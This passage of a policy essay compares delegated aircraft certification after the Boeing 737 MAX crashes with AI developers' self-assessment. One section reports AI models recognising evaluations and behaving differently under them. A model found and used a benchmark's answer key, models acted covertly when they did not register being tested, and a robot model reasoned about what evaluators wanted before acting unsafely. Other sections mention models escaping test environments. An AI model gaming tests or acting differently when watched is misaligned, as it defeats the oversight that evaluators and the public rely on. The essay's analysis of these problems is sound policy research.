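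- At other companies, a unit member signed a form recommending that the FAA approve flight test data. Boeing's manual excluded this for the flight test reports that the FAA had retained, so no unit member had to vouch for the data in that way.

Boeing also restricted unit members' contact with the FAA. Members first had to try to settle questions inside the unit. The company's guidelines allowed them to contact FAA engineers directly only to understand one of the agency's documented methods of compliance, and they then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

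These differences support the claim that Boeing ran its unit badly. They also suggest that the FAA did not supervise very well. It had to approve Boeing's manual and decide what to delegate, and it accepted weaker arrangements from Boeing, its largest manufacturer, than from smaller companies.

Boeing was not the only company with problems, since the inspector general's 2015 audit had found recorded concerns about undue pressure at four companies. But supervision could detect the problem, because the FAA's Boeing office had interviewed unit members, made a finding about undue pressure and required corrective action. By 2019 the office had accumulated ten years of such corrective actions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA check them for recurring faults, which an attentive supervisor might have been expected to do already.

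### The criminal case

The best evidence that Boeing's conduct was to blame comes from a criminal case. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines and $243.6 million of it as a criminal penalty.

Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at low speed, but they did not tell the group, and the group left MCAS out of its final report on training.

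This fits the defenders' account in two respects. Prosecutors accepted that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The technical pilots dealt with the FAA on behalf of Boeing as the applicant, so they would have had the same job and the same opportunity to mislead the agency if the FAA had made every finding itself.

The department charged only one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, who had been the MAX's chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud in less than two hours. Boeing's admission still stands, since a jury can doubt one man's guilt without believing that the company was candid. But the acquittal makes it less certain that a couple of employees deliberately deceived the regulator. An employee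 working from out-of-date information would also fit what investigators found elsewhere at Boeing.

In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, the judge in the case against Boeing, ruled that the 346 people would not have died without the conspiracy. The Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, and two months later the company agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected that deal in December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. O'Connor disagreed that this served the public interest, but he dismissed the charge in November 2025, which left Boeing without a conviction despite its admission.

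### Can dishonesty be an outside cause?

Boeing failed to tell the FAA many things without committing fraud, which weakens an argument defenders could draw from the company's admission, that no certification system can be expected to withstand fraud. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes information about MCAS as disjointed both within Boeing and in what it told the FAA. It cites the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that Boeing never fully assessed how an unwanted activation would appear to pilots. According to Roll Call, the Democratic staff found that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He therefore could not have warned the FAA about either.

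Every regulator depends on what applicants tell it, so dishonesty would be a danger even without delegation. But under delegation, a misleading description can also keep FAA engineers from examining a system at all, because the depth of their review depends partly on what the applicant discloses, as the Special Committee acknowledged.

The system therefore also has to be designed for dishonesty. Aviation systems are already designed for other human failings. A NASA official reminded the Special Committee that every complex safety system built and maintained by people will suffer malfunctions and human error. When billions of dollars depend on approval, a company withholding bad news is at least as foreseeable as a pilot reacting slowly.

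Delegation can continue, but a supervisor needs ways to learn about a design that do not depend on the company's summary of it. The FAA had one in its own test pilots, who knew that MCAS operated at low speed because they had flown the aircraft. The 2021 agreement also records that other Boeing employees had told other FAA officials about the extension to low speed. If any of these people had told the training group or the engineer reviewing the safety assessment, the technical pilots' silence would have mattered much less. The defenders are right on this point, since the FAA could have fixed the problem without taking any work back from Boeing.

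The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested other changes that are compatible with delegation. The panel could not tell how the items that Boeing presented to the FAA's staff were chosen. Other authorities publish guidelines for choosing them, typically based on how critical or novel an item is and on past experience. The panel also wanted the FAA to reject a description of a function if it is scattered across several documents, and to demand evidence for a manufacturer's assumptions.

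### What it would mean for AI

For AI, this view implies that developers should keep testing their own models, but under a competent regulator that can take back decisions it has delegated. Developers already have the specialists, the computing power and the versions of their models without safeguards. A regulator could approve the developers' procedures, reserve the most dangerous questions for its own staff and leave the rest to the developers.

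The Special Committee, the Joint Authorities Technical Review and the House Republicans discussed aircraft and did not extend their conclusions to AI. Among AI developers, Anthropic comes closest to this view, recommending that third parties judge developers' safety arguments. It does not base this recommendation on the MAX, and it would benefit from a system that let it keep doing the testing, though it would also lose the final decision.

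Such a regulator would have to choose what to examine without relying on the developer's own description. If it examined only the models that Anthropic had judged significantly more capable than their predecessors, for example, it would repeat the FAA's mistake with MCAS. It would need to run some of its own tests on every new model, including those the developer considers minor changes.

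## The view that aircraft certification is a poor model for AI

A regulator that tested every new AI model itself would still have to decide which results were good enough. The FAA can compare an airliner with thousands of written requirements, which rest on decades of flights and accidents. AI has no comparable body of rules or experience. Some writers conclude that an agency like the FAA would have the power to approve AI models but would not know enough to use it well.

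The dispute is about approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on test results. The FAA does this for aircraft designs, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does it for medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the same for AI, modeled mainly on the FAA's type certificate. It takes several of the difficulties it discusses from *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Daniel Carpenter, who has written a book about the FDA, and Carson Ezell.

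Under the plan in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need the regulator's permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would write a certification basis for the model, as the FAA does for an aircraft, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each requirement. A model that met them all would receive a "deployment card" stating how the developer could use it and with what protections. *Certified Safe* rates both writing the requirements and showing that a model meets them as "deep" challenges.

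### Listing what can go wrong

Carpenter and Ezell's central objection, as quoted in *Certified Safe*, is that approval regulation suits fields with "large samples and well-defined risks". The FAA's rule for commercial space launches, for example, limits the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast to 0.0001. Applicants can calculate the expected number because engineers know how rockets break up and where the pieces fall.

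Regulators usually write such rules by imagining a failure and requiring something that prevents it or limits the harm. For example, both pilots might become incapacitated, so the FAA requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. Regulators could do the same for AI, but they have much less experience to draw on. Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators may wrongly assume future harms will be no worse than past ones. A model could also meet each requirement and still be dangerous because of how its weaknesses combine. Regulators would also have to revise the requirements constantly, since models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years.

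This weakens the aviation precedent, because an AI regulator would have to rely on judgement where an FAA engineer can often apply a rule. But it doesn't strengthen the case for self-assessment, because the developer has no reliable list either and writes the standard it will be judged by. Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are nascent. Without an agreed standard, an outsider who thinks a developer has judged its model too leniently cannot point to a rule it broke.

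*Certified Safe* suggests that a regulator might manage without exact probabilities by ruling out clearly unacceptable risks and requiring developers to make the rest "as low as reasonably practicable". That seems workable, but someone has to decide what is practicable, and a company racing its competitors will tend to set a lower standard than the public would.

### How many tests would be enough?

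Testing alone cannot show that a failure is as rare as aviation requires. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failing and the trials are independent. The probability of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

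p ≈ 3/n

The limit for a hazardous failure is 1 in 10 million flight hours. Showing that a system meets it would take this many hours without a failure:

n = 3 / (1/10,000,000) = 30,000,000

One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for more than 3,400 years, or 100 aircraft for 34 years. The FAA's review of the MAX included 297 test flights. Even if those had been a random sample of airline flights, having no failures would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1% per flight.

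Aircraft makers therefore rely on analysis of the design. Engineers divide a system into parts, measure how often each part fails, and work out which combinations of failures would be dangerous. If two sensors each fail once in 10,000 hours, and nothing makes them fail together, the chance of losing both in the same hour is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

About 30,000 hours of testing each sensor without a failure can support a claim that would take 300 million hours to test directly. The calculation holds only if the failures are independent and the list of dangerous combinations is complete. Boeing's analysis of MCAS left out the effect of one false sensor reading on the software.

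Software does not wear out, so failure rates are not much use for describing mistakes in its design. The industry addresses these mistakes through development assurance, a disciplined process for checking that the requirements are right and that the finished system meets them. The process is stricter when a failure would be more serious. Boeing chose to follow the industry's development assurance standard on the MAX, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found places where Boeing's processes could have met the standard's aims more robustly.

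An AI developer cannot do either of these things in the same way. A language model is an enormous set of numbers produced by training, with no separate components that have known failure rates, and no engineer wrote down what each number was supposed to do. Developers instead test for dangerous capabilities, surround the model with safeguards, and sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Anthropic's Risk Report, with its eight claims, has this form. *Certified Safe* mentions a proposal to give each claim in such an argument a probability and combine them, as engineers combine the failure rates of parts. These probabilities would mostly be experts' estimates.

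AI developers do have the advantage of cheap tests. A company could run 30 million automated conversations with a model, but if it generated them from a few thousand templates, the conversations would not be independent. They would not be representative either, because an attacker does not choose prompts at random and will keep trying until one works. Even a failure rate of one in 10 million would mean ten failures a day for a model that handled 100 million requests a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude answers, but not if they gave someone help with a weapon.

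Developers can avoid the problem of rare failures by arguing that a model is unable to do something dangerous. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons. Such arguments need far fewer trials, but they no longer hold once models become capable enough, and they assume that the test showed the model's full ability.

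### When the product recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a wing bends by the same amount whether or not an inspector is watching. A closer precedent, which *Certified Safe* mentions, is Volkswagen's "defeat devices", software that reduced a car's emissions when it detected a test. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

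*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence published by AI companies that models can recognise when they are being tested. During a web research test called BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out from the style of the questions that they probably came from a benchmark, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. In other work, Anthropic examined models' internal activity and found signs that they recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

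Whether a model recognises a test matters for safety only if this changes what the model does. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning.

Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the problem as the difference between how often a model does something in tests and how often it does it in ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the regulator's limit for ordinary use is 10%. If being tested suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the real rate is:

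5% + 20% = 25%

The model passes even though it is at two and a half times the limit. There is also a proof that a single average score cannot reveal the gap between the two settings, however many trials it includes. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other can have the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. A few hundred trials that the model cannot recognise as tests may therefore be better evidence than 30 million that it can.

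Developers usually estimate how often a model recognises tests by searching its written reasoning for remarks to that effect. This is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared two of Anthropic's models, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report the results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
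|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The second row alone makes the newer model look easier to test. Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to try out three families of methods for detecting recognition in a model's internal activity, but none worked reliably.

Researchers still disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. On hazardous tasks, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Part of that gap may exist because obviously dangerous tasks are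 easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct response might be to refuse, then decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and did so.

Better tests may not solve the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the dangers evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect that it is being tested.

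This difference from aviation weakens the precedent the most, because a certificate depends on the tested product behaving like the product in use. It also makes self-assessment riskier. A government's tests would have the same flaw, but a developer can choose which measure of test recognition to publish, and it holds most of the records of ordinary use that an outsider would need to compare with test behavior.

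### A design that keeps changing

AI models are short-lived compared with the designs that type certificates cover. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing approval requirements, says newer models replace them after 10 to 15 months. An amended type certificate takes three to five years, so an AI model that went through a process that long would be obsolete before anyone could use it. The FDA takes six to ten months to review a new drug after the company finishes its trials, and even that would use up much of a model's useful life.

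An AI system also changes after release, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and add automatic monitoring and a new review after any major change. This is closer to how regulators supervise an airline than to how they certify an aircraft type.

Regulators may even struggle to say which AI models need approval, whereas airliners are easy to recognise. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI rule, in force or in draft, assumed that models improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power and data, and that events had already undermined this assumption. *Certified Safe* also bases its plan on a computing threshold, though it acknowledges that the threshold may be inadequate. But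 this is a reason to choose a better threshold, and lawmakers can add other criteria, such as a company's revenue.

The speed of AI development might help the regulator by giving developers more reason to keep its trust. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies have strong reasons to behave well towards the FDA because their profits depend on a steady stream of new approvals. *Certified Safe* extends this argument to AI developers, who would need approval for a new model every year or so and could quickly fall behind if the regulator stopped trusting them. An aircraft maker needs approval for a new design much less often, which may help explain why Boeing risked misleading the FAA.

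Without a regulator, fast releases mainly increase the risk of self-assessment, because the developer has less time for its own tests.

### Harm before release

An aircraft can hurt passengers only after the FAA has approved it and an airline has put it into service. An AI model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, as Brundage and colleagues note. Someone may steal the model and get nearly everything the developer paid to create. The developer may also give it access to internal systems to write code or conduct research. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for AI legislation, published in October 2026, covers dangers that include autonomous agents escaping from secure test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

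A certificate required only before release would not address these dangers, and a developer might be tempted to avoid it. *Certified Safe* describes a company that copies a model as soon as its supervised training ends and secretly gives the copy to its own engineers. The paper rates this as another deep challenge and suggests protecting whistleblowers as one defence.

A better precedent may be an activity where the experiment itself is dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares large training runs with rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments, which need a regulator's approval before they begin. It proposes that developers first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually wait for approval.

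Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on November 30, 2026 that US law require risk assessments of the models companies train and use internally, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which suggests how much shorter a voluntary wait may be when competitors do not have to follow the same rule.

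Earlier that month, Lorica (2026) had considered a similar idea in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He is sceptical of new AI rules but thought that evaluating internal models before they help to build their successors was practical in principle. He questioned who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. For models used internally, the developer now usually does both. Customers and outside researchers cannot notice mistakes in a model they have never seen, so self-assessment has fewer checks for internal models than for released ones.

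### Records, investigators and the power to refuse

Aviation's operating record provides evidence that testing cannot. US airlines operate more than ten million flights a year, and *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths on them between 2010 and 2024. The older 737 flight control system operated safely for 200 million hours, which by the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below about 1 in 67 million hours, well within the limit for a hazardous failure. After a crash, investigators independent of both the manufacturer and the FAA look for the cause, and the FAA can require changes to every aircraft of that type.

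Popular AI models accumulate use far faster than aircraft do, so regulators could still have substantial data despite the models' short lives. But developers hold most of that data, and it can be hard to tell whether a model contributed to a crime or an accident. A good record is also weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe, just as the 737's record was weak evidence about MCAS. A legislature could help by creating an independent investigator with access to developers' records, since developers will otherwise largely investigate their own failures.

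AI developers' self-assessment is riskier than delegated aircraft certification because no US regulator can refuse to approve an AI system. That alone does not make aircraft certification a poor model, since Congress could create this power. The technical differences between aircraft and AI would be harder to address through legislation.

### Aircraft are less tidy than the comparison suggests

The contrast describes aircraft certification as it is supposed to work. In practice, the design of MCAS changed, and Boeing's safety documents did not keep up. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that the certification process had enough ways to account for changes during a programme, which typically lasts about five years.

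The standards were not uniform either, because the MAX had to meet some rules dating from the first 737 in 1967 and others from the time of Boeing's application, along with special conditions and exemptions. Boeing also did not derive all its numbers from measurements. It assumed, for example, that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the control column, but the crews on the two flights that crashed did not act as assumed.

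Aviation has a version of the problem with tests too, because test pilots know which fault to expect. The FAA makes them wait before recovering, which is a crude correction for this known bias, but AI evaluators do not yet know how large a correction they need.

In his letter introducing the panel's findings, Christopher Hart wrote that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, the rules are less likely to cover every situation. To that extent, complying with all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety". The panel therefore wanted the FAA to encourage manufacturers to concentrate on making safe products, with compliance following from that, and to have safety specialists who are independent of the design team and can influence the design.

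This weakens the claim that AI is too uncertain for certification, because the FAA has never had a complete list of failures and flying has become very safe anyway. But it is also a reason to be wary of certifying AI against a list. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cautioned that methods developed for simpler systems might not adequately cover complex ones. Engineers understand most parts of an airliner well and need to give special attention to a few new functions, whereas nearly everything in a frontier AI model would need that attention.

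### Premature or overdue?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these differences. One is that approval would do more harm than good. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that concerns about models finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities are legitimate, but calls government approval the wrong response. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that a model is a general-purpose tool, unlike a pill for one disease, so holding it back would delay all its uses, including reading medical scans and finding the same vulnerabilities so that people can fix them. The delay would do real but limited harm, because people could keep using the previous model during the review and would lose only the improvement.

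A second worry is that officials would abuse an approval power for political ends. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, argues in a commentary that they would probably use it to punish companies they disliked, and that the danger is especially high for products that can create expressive content. The US government can already interrupt access to AI models by other means. Export restrictions cut off access to two of Anthropic's models from June 12 to July 1, 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. This makes the fear of arbitrary decisions more credible, but it also shows that they can happen without a licensing law. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal might limit officials more than the present arrangement does.

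The best argument that approval is premature follows from the technical problems. If nobody can say which tests would show that a model is safe, a regulator may approve models on weak evidence, and its certificate would give customers more confidence than the tests justify.

The same ignorance can also lead to the opposite conclusion. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, observes that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on a company being able to pay for harm afterwards. Because a company could not pay for a catastrophe, the article calls for licensing and independent tests before release. The law would probably allow this. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval by the FAA, the FDA and the US nuclear regulator, and finds that Congress could constitutionally create a general scheme for AI, though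 this finding does not show whether the scheme would work.

The FDA's history is some evidence for the supporters' view, because the agency began regulating before its methods were mature. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before sale. The FDA at first had only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress did not require trials showing that drugs worked until 1962, after another disaster. *Certified Safe* tells this story as a warning about AI. The same history also shows that a regulator can start with weak tools and improve them, though the FDA learned partly from deaths on a scale that society could survive.

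Both sides accept that current tests cannot prove a frontier model safe, but they disagree about what should happen in the meantime. Approval regulation makes a developer wait if it cannot make the case that its model is safe, while self-assessment lets it release the model unless its own policy or judgement prevents it. Which is better depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and the evidence from aviation cannot settle that.

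Several American proposals from 2026 fall between the two. In June, Anthropic proposed FAA-style tests, after which the government could block or reverse a release, while OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Cantwell's framework calls for federal standards and independent pre-release audits.

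The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated is much narrower than the company's comparison with the FAA suggests. According to The News International, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An aircraft maker must show that its design complies before anyone may fly in the aircraft, whereas under this bill an AI developer could go ahead unless the government showed that the model was dangerous.

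Amodei's proposals of November 30 would go further. According to InfoCom, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and the law would allow blocking the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in its safeguards. Legislation had largely stalled by then, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected this could change when Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January, despite possible resistance from the White House.

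## Whether employees can certify against their employer's interest

A law requiring approval of AI models would probably still leave developers' own staff to run most of the tests, because few other people have the skills and the access. Critics of delegation think a regulator should not rely on such people to make findings that cost their employer money. Defenders think it can, as long as someone protects those employees from retaliation. The FAA uses the term "undue pressure" for an employer's interference with a unit member's work for the agency. Most of the evidence about such pressure comes from Boeing, and some of it covers how well the company's later protections worked.

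### Boeing's survey of its unit members

In November 2016, at the height of the work on certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA, and more than 520 took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had met it more than once:

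0.39 × 0.80 ≈ 0.31

So almost a third of the respondents thought it had happened to them repeatedly.

They identified eight problems in their comments, including a high workload, the schedule, and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and one of Boeing's technical experts. All three can arise without a manager threatening anyone. An engineer with too many documents to review and a deadline to meet may approve a doubtful one just to get through them all, and a rule against interference would do little to prevent that.

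The survey is limited as evidence. Boeing had 1,399 unit members in early 2020, and if the unit was about as large in 2016, only about 37% of them answered. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measured perceived pressure, not whether anyone approved something unsafe because of it. But Boeing ran the survey for its own use, so it was not the work of the company's critics. The 61% who reported no pressure may also include people who never disagreed with the company, so that figure doesn't show that most unit members could withstand pressure.

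At a hearing in October 2019, members of Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the 39% of surveyed employees who felt undue pressure. He answered with a different result from the survey, that 97% of employees understood how to report such pressure. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, added that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it. Both men may have been right, but if nearly everyone knew the reporting procedure and two in five still felt pressure, more training in it was unlikely to solve the problem.

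### What happened to concerns inside Boeing

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's engineering unit members. It suggested that the pressure might come from conflicting priorities and a working environment that did not support the FAA's requirements. The panel did not quantify this finding, but it identified the procedures that kept unit members away from the agency. Members had to take questions to the unit first, were limited in what they could ask FAA engineers, and needed a summary of any conversation.

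A company might want such rules for innocent reasons, such as keeping its dealings with a regulator consistent. But an employee who suspected Boeing of withholding information would have had to tell the company about any call to the FAA and what it covered, and a call about a general safety concern might have broken the rules. The panel recommended that unit members be able to talk to FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action or process violation".

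Some unit members questioned MCAS inside Boeing in 2015 and 2016, despite the commercial pressure on the MAX. This counts against the strict claim that employees cannot act against their employer's interest, although their questions never reached the FAA.

The conflict of interest also began before any unit member saw a document. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not identify an independent safety group at Boeing that coordinated the analysis of systems. Each team both designed its system and assessed its safety. The first formally independent reviewer was therefore often a unit member, who also worked for Boeing.

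### Whistleblowers at Boeing and GE

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) includes evidence from another manufacturer, GE Aviation. The committee's Democratic staff interviewed seven named whistleblowers who had worked for the FAA, Boeing or GE Aviation. One of them, Richard Kucera, an engineer on GE's GE9X engine programme, said he was responsible on the FAA's behalf for conformity tests, which check that an engine matches its approved design, and also for preparing GE's engines to pass them. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

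Kucera's problem was different from the one in Boeing's survey. Even if nobody had pressed him to pass an engine, he would have been checking his own work, and the FAA would have lost the second opinion that an inspection is supposed to provide. A regulator can prevent this fairly easily by forbidding unit members to judge work they prepared, but it is much harder to remove their dependence on an employer for pay and promotion.

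The seven people chose to come forward, so their accounts do not show how common such conflicts are, and one party's staff wrote the report. Even so, Kucera's account is some evidence that undue pressure is not limited to Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee also reported that the acting head of the FAA's Boeing office was investigating undue pressure at Boeing in late 2021, about a year after Congress passed its reforms.

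Another of the seven, Ed Pierson, was a senior manager at the Boeing factory that assembled the MAX and did not certify anything for the FAA. In June 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted employees were circumventing established processes, and he recommended stopping the production line temporarily. He got a meeting after more than five weeks and a second email. When Pierson said that the military would stop in such circumstances, the programme head replied, by Pierson's account, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production, and Pierson retired early that August.

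After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board. After the second crash he wrote to the FAA, which took five months to arrange an interview and did so only under public pressure from Congress. The House staff found no evidence that the factory problems he described contributed to either crash, but his experience shows how little an employee may achieve by speaking up without authority over the decision. Unit members have some authority because they can refuse to make a finding that the company needs.

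### The review of Boeing's reforms

After the crashes, Boeing opened an internal reporting system called Speak Up in 2019. In 2021 it separated the administration of its ODA from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members.

The best evidence on whether these changes protected anyone is the FAA expert panel's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which Congress ordered in the 2020 reform act. The review covered companies with an ODA for designing and producing large airliners, which in practice meant only Boeing. The panel's 24 members included specialists from NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines and manufacturers. The panel first met in March 2023 and finished in February 2024.

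The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two of its unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees at every level from the production line to the board. *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (FAA, 2024) contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA accepted all the recommendations in September 2024.

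The FAA expert panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not eliminated them. Boeing could still punish a unit member through salary decisions or furlough rankings. Some unit members said their managers had begun to treat them differently, or had changed their assignments without being asked, after concerns about interference came up. It would be hard to prove that any one of these changes was retaliation, since managers reassign people for many reasons.

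Parts of the new structure had mostly not been put into practice. Some engineering unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Unit members' company supervisors, who had authority over their pay and careers, also took part in the annual audits of their work for the FAA. Managers could end up investigating safety reports from their own part of the company. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to take problems to their managers, who did not consistently enter them in the company's safety system.

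The panel also looked at what Boeing paid its executives for. Product safety contributed 5 of the 116 percentage points in the company's score for annual bonuses in 2022:

5/116 ≈ 4%

Other measures in the formula may also have rewarded careful work. But a unit member who delayed an aircraft over a safety concern would have faced managers whose bonuses depended mostly on things other than safety.

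Unit members do sometimes decide against the company. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing, as the applicant, made agreements with FAA managers that overruled a decision by the unit member and the agency's oversight team, without consulting either. The critics are right that a company can get around an employee who refuses, but in these cases Boeing apparently did so with the regulator's help, not because the employee lacked independence. Protecting unit members from Boeing would do little good if FAA managers then overruled them.

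Protecting unit members also has drawbacks. Some unit members and other employees had become hesitant to discuss compliance with one another because a heated discussion could look like interference. Part of the case for delegation is that unit members are close to the design and understand it, and they will understand it less well if their colleagues avoid them. The panel also objected to FAA staff asking unit members for information outside their delegated work, such as how Boeing was managing its suppliers. Avoiding such questions keeps the unit member's role clear, but it also discourages informal conversations through which the FAA might have learned about MCAS.

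The panel used mostly qualitative methods, so it could not estimate how many unit members had suffered retaliation. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published report. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well its reforms for unit members were working, but Boeing supplied none.

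Better measurements of interference should be possible. Since September 2022 the FAA has required companies with an ODA to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results to the agency. The number of allegations alone would be difficult to interpret, because a rise could mean that managers were applying more pressure or that employees trusted the reporting system more. Boeing or the FAA could help resolve this by repeating the 2016 survey with the same questions. Congress has also required annual ethics training for unit members, under a May 2024 law recorded in *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*. Training may help members recognise a conflict of interest, but their employer still sets their pay.

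### Who can refuse at an AI company

Employees who test AI models face similar pressures from schedules and managers, and any who own shares in the company may also lose money if it delays a release. Unlike these employees, a Boeing unit member who acts for the FAA is legally required to follow the agency's policies and directives, even when the company would prefer otherwise.

No AI employee appears to owe a regulator a comparable duty. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models place their duties on the company. A safety researcher who believed that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold but said nothing would fail the public, but would not necessarily breach a duty to any regulator. The researcher would also have no legally required signature to withhold.

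The power to stop a release depends on each AI company's own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could presumably refuse one, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise the company's leadership. Unlike members of an aircraft manufacturer's certification unit, who answer to the FAA, the people who make the safety judgement at these companies answer to no one outside them.

The law offers some protection to employees who speak up. SB 53 covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. In the European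 Union, the general whistleblower directive also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

These protections are useful but narrow. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, so an employee can report a violation of it. An employee who thinks the framework itself is too weak must show a danger serious enough to meet the law's other test. The protections also exclude many engineers whose main job is not managing risk, although they may be the first to notice a problem.

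The 2020 act extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, and unit members can also refuse to make a finding. An AI developer's employee who strongly objects to a release can, at most, warn someone who may have no power to delay it.

### When nobody notices the pressure

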